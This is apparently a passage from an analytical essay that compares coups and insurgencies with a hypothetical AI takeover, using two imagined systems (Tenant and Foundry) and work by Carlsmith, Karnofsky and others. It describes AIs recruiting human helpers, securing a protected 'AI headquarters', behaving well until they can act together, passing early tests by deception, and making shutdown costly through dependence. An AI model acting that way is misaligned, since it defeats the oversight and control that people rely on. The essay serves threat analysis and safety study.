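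Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and testing it for secret loyalties. They also recommend buying military systems from several suppliers and never letting one person command enough of them to seize power. They admit that such rules are hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, for example, authorities may disagree about what is legal. A determined leader might also remove the safeguards first, although Davidson's team thinks many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance.

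Officials who deal with coups now have more ordinary worries about AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a guide for American policymakers, mentions that AI can be used to produce and spread false information. If Singh is right that officers act on what they believe about one another, such false information could change the outcome of a coup.

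### What each route borrows

| Condition | Conquest by a small force | Coup | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular support | Comes from the empire's local enemies | Needed only if soldiers, officials or crowds resist | Perhaps unnecessary, if AI does the work of those who refuse |
| Territory | Allied cities, or ports supplied by sea | The state's own | The state's own |
| Administration | Local rulers kept on as puppets | The existing ministries | The existing ministries, partly run by AI |
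| Outside sponsors | Some reinforcements from home | Helpful but often unnecessary | The AI's supplier, unless the plotters control it |
| Weak opponent | Empires divided by war or weakened by disease | Units that wait to see who wins | Waiting units, or AI systems that obey the plotters |

A small group can seize power without spending years building forces and institutions as rebels do, but only where others have already built the ones it needs. Generals and ministers can therefore stage coups, while nearly all groups that use terrorism cannot. A coup also gives its leaders no more territory than the old government held. Mali's officers, for example, took over the government in Bamako but not the villages that JNIM taxes.

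## Which of these conditions would an AI need?

An AI system that tried to seize power would start inside institutions and infrastructure that people had built, as officers in a coup do. It would run on a company's computers and draw electricity from a public grid, and it might already work for a government. In an AI takeover, an AI system, or several acting together, would gain control over people or territory, and humans could not reverse it. No such takeover has happened, so the evidence consists of arguments, a few exercises, and figures on computers and robots.

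### How easy would a takeover have to be?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that power is useful for almost any goal, so a very capable AI with a badly chosen goal would have reason to seek power over people. *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of his report, explains that he divided the danger into steps, estimated the probability of each and multiplied the results. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 5 per cent, and a year later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

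The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a very different view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining much power. They call catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals a speculative risk, meaning nobody yet knows whether the risk is above zero.

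In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith points out that the classic arguments assume an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, the AI faces a much harder choice.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation with people at 60. It gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If any one of four routes would be enough, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, so the AI would try. But if it needs four conditions at once, and has an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each, its chance of success is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, so it does better by cooperating.

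The calculation treats the chances as independent, but in human wars one condition often helped bring about another. Even so, an AI that needs most of the five supporting conditions is in a much weaker position than one that needs only one or two.

Two imagined AI systems, Tenant and Foundry, both want to rule a country whose people would object if they knew. Tenant exists only as software in data centres that it rents from several companies. It can do anything a skilled person could do from a computer at home. Foundry has the same abilities and also runs robotic factories and a force of armed drones and ground robots.

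### Popular support

Popular support gave human rebels recruits, food, money and information, and it kept their neighbours quiet. Copies could replace many of the recruits. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs would not have to be cleverer than people to defeat them, because there could be so many AIs. (Karnofsky now works at the AI company Anthropic, a job he discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.)

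His estimate assumes that developing the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The same amount of computing could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or run 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. Both assumptions are rough. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million copies, still far more than the number of members any rebel group has ever had.

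Copies of an AI can write software, do research and earn money, but they can't carry a crate, and human physical work is much harder to replace. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number of industrial robots in use rose 9 per cent in 2025, to a record 5 million. Most of them are arms fixed in one place that weld or lift the same part all day, so they cannot drive to a substation and replace a transformer.

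Humanoid robots might eventually do such work. More than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*). HumanoidMegaHub, an industry news site, cites a Counterpoint Research total of more than 38,000 by the end of September. That is fewer than the number of Taliban fighters in 2021, even by the United Nations' lowest estimate. Most of the robots are still in laboratories and showrooms (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). According to *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), the founder of one robot-maker estimates that the number working is in the low thousands and says buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

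These numbers could soon be out of date. Sellers also reports that shipments quadrupled in 2026. If they quadrupled every year, they would grow from 50,000 robots a year to more than 3 million within three years, but that growth may not continue, and the robots may not be able to repair a power station.

For now, people have to mine the copper, make the chips and replace the parts that fail. They do not have to like the AI or even know about it. A technician who changes a faulty drive for a wage keeps Tenant running, just as a villager who dislikes the rebels but sells them rice keeps them fed. Tenant and the rebels therefore need people's labour but not their approval, though Tenant may need its workers' approval too once they find out about it. Without electricity, Tenant might fail within four hours, much sooner than Kapp, who lasted four days without the help of officials and workers.

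Tenant would also find it hard to keep people quiet. Villagers seldom inform on rebels who live close enough to take revenge. But an engineer who notices something odd about a customer's computers can report it to her employer at very little risk, because Tenant has nobody to send after her. Foundry could threaten her only where its machines could reach her.

The two sides disagree about whether an AI could talk people into helping it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They note that participants in AI persuasion experiments are asked to give up very little. In one well-known study, the largest sacrifices were acts such as donating a £20 bonus to charity. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that their predictions about persuasion and forecasting have already failed or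 soon will.

The history of armed groups suggests that this dispute matters less than either side thinks. The Taliban won over Afghan garrisons by making surrender the soldiers' best choice. An AI with money or protection to offer could find helpers without being unusually persuasive. Karnofsky suggests, for example, that AIs might win human allies by sincerely promising to treat them better after the takeover.

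### Territory

Holding land let rebels train, store weapons and tax harvests, but it also made them easier to find. An AI needs data centres rather than harvests, and data centres depend on power plants and chip factories. All of these are large buildings at known addresses, so a large AI system is harder to hide than a guerrilla leader, who can live in a cave for years.

Tenant has one advantage over any human group: it can survive the loss of a building if copies are running elsewhere. But every copy needs the same kind of specialised machine, so Tenant can run only in places that a government could list.

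Karnofsky accepts this difficulty. If everyone could see that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, he writes, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies might own it, or a government might agree to protect it, which would make it a sanctuary in the terms used for rebels. He thinks it could eventually become strong enough that others would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today, and the AIs would then have territorial control.

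Rebels usually gained territory or state power where the state was weak or absent, as in rural Mali. Most of the machines that an AI needs are where states are strongest. China alone installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). An AI that tried to hold those factories would face the Chinese army. It could avoid a strong state by moving to a region like the Sahara, but it would have very little electricity there.

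Foundry needs territory even more than Tenant does, because it has more to lose. Its factories, like the Islamic State's refineries, would be easy to bomb, so its forces would have to guard them and the power lines and roads that serve them. A factory that can build robots but not their chips stops when its stock of chips runs out, so Foundry would also have to hold the chip factories or keep trading with whoever did.

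### Administration

Courts and tax offices gave rebels information and regular income, and let them control villages with fewer guards. This would probably be the easiest condition for a capable AI to meet. HTS took over Syria with fewer than 7,000 civil servants of its own. Either imagined system could assign that many unsalaried copies of itself to keep land registers and assess taxes within hours.

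But a judgment about who owns a field has little effect if nobody can make the loser leave. The League's judge had fighters in the next house to enforce rulings. Tenant has no fighters, so it could keep a government's records but couldn't enforce a decision. It also doesn't need to tax anyone if its copies can earn enough. Foundry could enforce decisions with its machines, though it would only need to do so where it meant to rule.

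Neither system would have to build a government from nothing, because governments may hand over the work. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect states to use AI to do officials' work because it can run day and night and may cost less. If it stays under control, it also won't take bribes or build a personal following. A state that refused to automate could fall behind its rivals.

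Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that organisations would be so careless. They argue that a system has to perform reliably in unimportant jobs long before anyone gives it important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Owners can also audit a system, limit what it has access to, and fit devices that stop it automatically when something goes wrong.

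This is a good answer to fears about clumsy or over-literal machines. It is less convincing against an AI that behaves well while weak and changes once it has power, because such an AI would pass every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers already test for it and can examine a system's inner workings, and that better AI makes deception easier to detect. Whether that is enough depends on how reliable those inspections become. Their essay also leaves out military AI, so it offers little reassurance about Foundry's drones.

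### Outside sponsors

Sponsors gave rebels weapons, money and refuge, and rebels whose sponsors withdrew usually lost. Tenant depends completely on its landlords, who may not realise they are sponsoring it. Any of them can end the contract. To survive discovery, Tenant would need a host that knowingly kept it running, as Pakistan knowingly sheltered the Taliban.

Such a host is easy to imagine. A company might protect an AI that earned most of its profits, a government might protect one because it feared a rival's AI would get ahead, and a president might protect one that kept him in office. Each would expect to stay in charge, as the leader of an AI-enabled coup would.

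Rwanda expected that too, until Laurent Kabila turned against it. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create* argues that AI far more capable than people would likewise "absorb power, not grant it" to its makers. Leaders who believed this would be less willing to host an AI, but it would need only one leader who didn't believe it.

Foundry could do without a sponsor only if it could make or buy everything it used. Otherwise it would have the same trouble getting chips that the Islamic State had getting spare parts. A government might also have supplied Foundry's armed machines. That government would then have been its most important sponsor, even if it was also the first opponent Foundry had to overcome.

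### A weak opponent

Many of the rebels who won fought armies that were already collapsing. An AI could benefit from a government that did not know whom it was fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran to see how the United States might respond to such a crisis. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former officials, played the president's senior security advisers after a fictional cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and public utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

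Their advice depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to mobilise quickly to stop China from moving against Taiwan if China was responsible, but they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks if an AI was, and they could not do both. They also thought the government had little ability to shut down particular machines, many of which belonged to private companies or came from abroad, and they did not know how much a wider shutdown would harm the economy.

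The exercises are evidence about governments rather than AI, because the scenario assumed that the agents had spread. Each session lasted two hours, and players with a prepared plan would probably have done better. The players did agree on some steps that would help no matter who was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of essential services.

The confusion would also help an AI only while it lasted. If everyone recognised the AI as a common threat, its enemies might unite, as the Islamic State's did. For this reason, players in all four exercises wanted to set up a channel to China in advance.

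Dependence is a more lasting weakness, as it was for the Afghan air force. If a country's ports, hospitals and tax offices relied on Tenant's copies, the government couldn't switch off the copies without hurting its own people, and it might tolerate a great deal before doing so. Karnofsky expects companies and governments to create this dependence themselves, because using AI is profitable. He imagines that hostile AIs would mostly behave well until they had a chance to act together.

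Karnofsky's argument relies heavily on his assumption that the AIs would act together. Some people hope that rival companies and governments, each with its own AI, would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the AIs joined forces, since only the total strength of AIs against humans would then matter. If they did not join forces, a government could use some systems to watch and fight others. Copies of a single AI might be harder to divide than the Tamil Tigers were, but systems from competing companies might have no goals in common.

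Mosul fell only after its defenders lost their nerve. But if an army had replaced many of its soldiers with machines, and those machines obeyed Foundry, it could lose them without any human soldier deserting.

| Condition | Tenant | Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Popular support | Needs people's labour and some silence, but not their approval | Needs less labour as its robots improve, and can threaten people nearby |
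| Territory | Needs data centres that it cannot defend | Needs to hold factories, power plants and a supply of chips |
| Administration | Doesn't need it until it governs people, and then cannot enforce decisions alone | Can supply its own |
| Outside sponsors | Needs a host at all times | Needs suppliers until it can make everything itself |
| Weak opponent | Needs one that is confused, divided or dependent on it | Needs one unless its forces can beat a national army |

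In this comparison, Tenant looks much like a small terrorist group. It can do harm and is hard to destroy completely, but it holds nothing it can defend. Unlike most such groups, it might earn a great deal of money and make itself useful to powerful people. Foundry is closer to a state and has many of a state's vulnerabilities.

### Losing power without a takeover

People could also lose power without any AI setting out to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to labour. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police.

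A government would lose little by ignoring its citizens if AI did the work, taxes came from company profits, and machines did the policing. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on taxpayers. The wars in Afghanistan and Colombia support the comparison, because armed groups there bargained with villagers whose taxes or silence they needed. A ruler who needed nothing from the population would have no such reason to bargain.

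This would not be an AI takeover as long as humans still gave the orders. But it could weaken people's ability to resist one, and Kulveit and colleagues think control might eventually pass to AI systems without any deliberate seizure of power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that society would resist this rather than drift into it. Jedlička argues that accounts like this one describe many processes that speed up the loss of control and none that slow it down. People react to what they expect a technology to do, so large movements for and against AI could arise before it had replaced many workers. Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and organise, and they answer that companies growing rich from AI would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

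Jedlička is probably right to expect open conflict, but either side could win. The timing of the conflict may matter more than its size, because a strike is powerful only while the strikers' work is still needed.

### Removing people instead of ruling them

An AI whose only goal was to get rid of people would have to meet different conditions. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a small team that studied whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he reports that it would be very hard, though not impossible. The AI would have to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that posed the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep running without human support. His team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these four conditions was missing.

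This AI would not need courts, taxes or an obedient population, because nobody would be left to govern. It would still need helpers and secrecy, so it would depend on some people's cooperation for a while. A weak opponent would also be useful.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, thinks that Vermeer's team studied the wrong problem. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants, and the Netherlands surrendered. The group argues that an AI that had gained control this way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace.

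The example makes conquest look easier than it was. A German army had already invaded the Netherlands, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died fighting it, and Germany then governed largely through Dutch officials. Tenant has no army. The group is still right that taking control of a country requires far fewer deaths than killing its whole population.

An AI that rules people can also use their labour. The Islamic State made Mosul's electricians repair power lines, and Foundry could make its subjects do the same and mine copper. If it killed them, its own machines would have to do that work from the first day. Only a few thousand humanoid robots are at work worldwide in late 2026, so an AI that removed people now would soon run out of electricity and spare parts.
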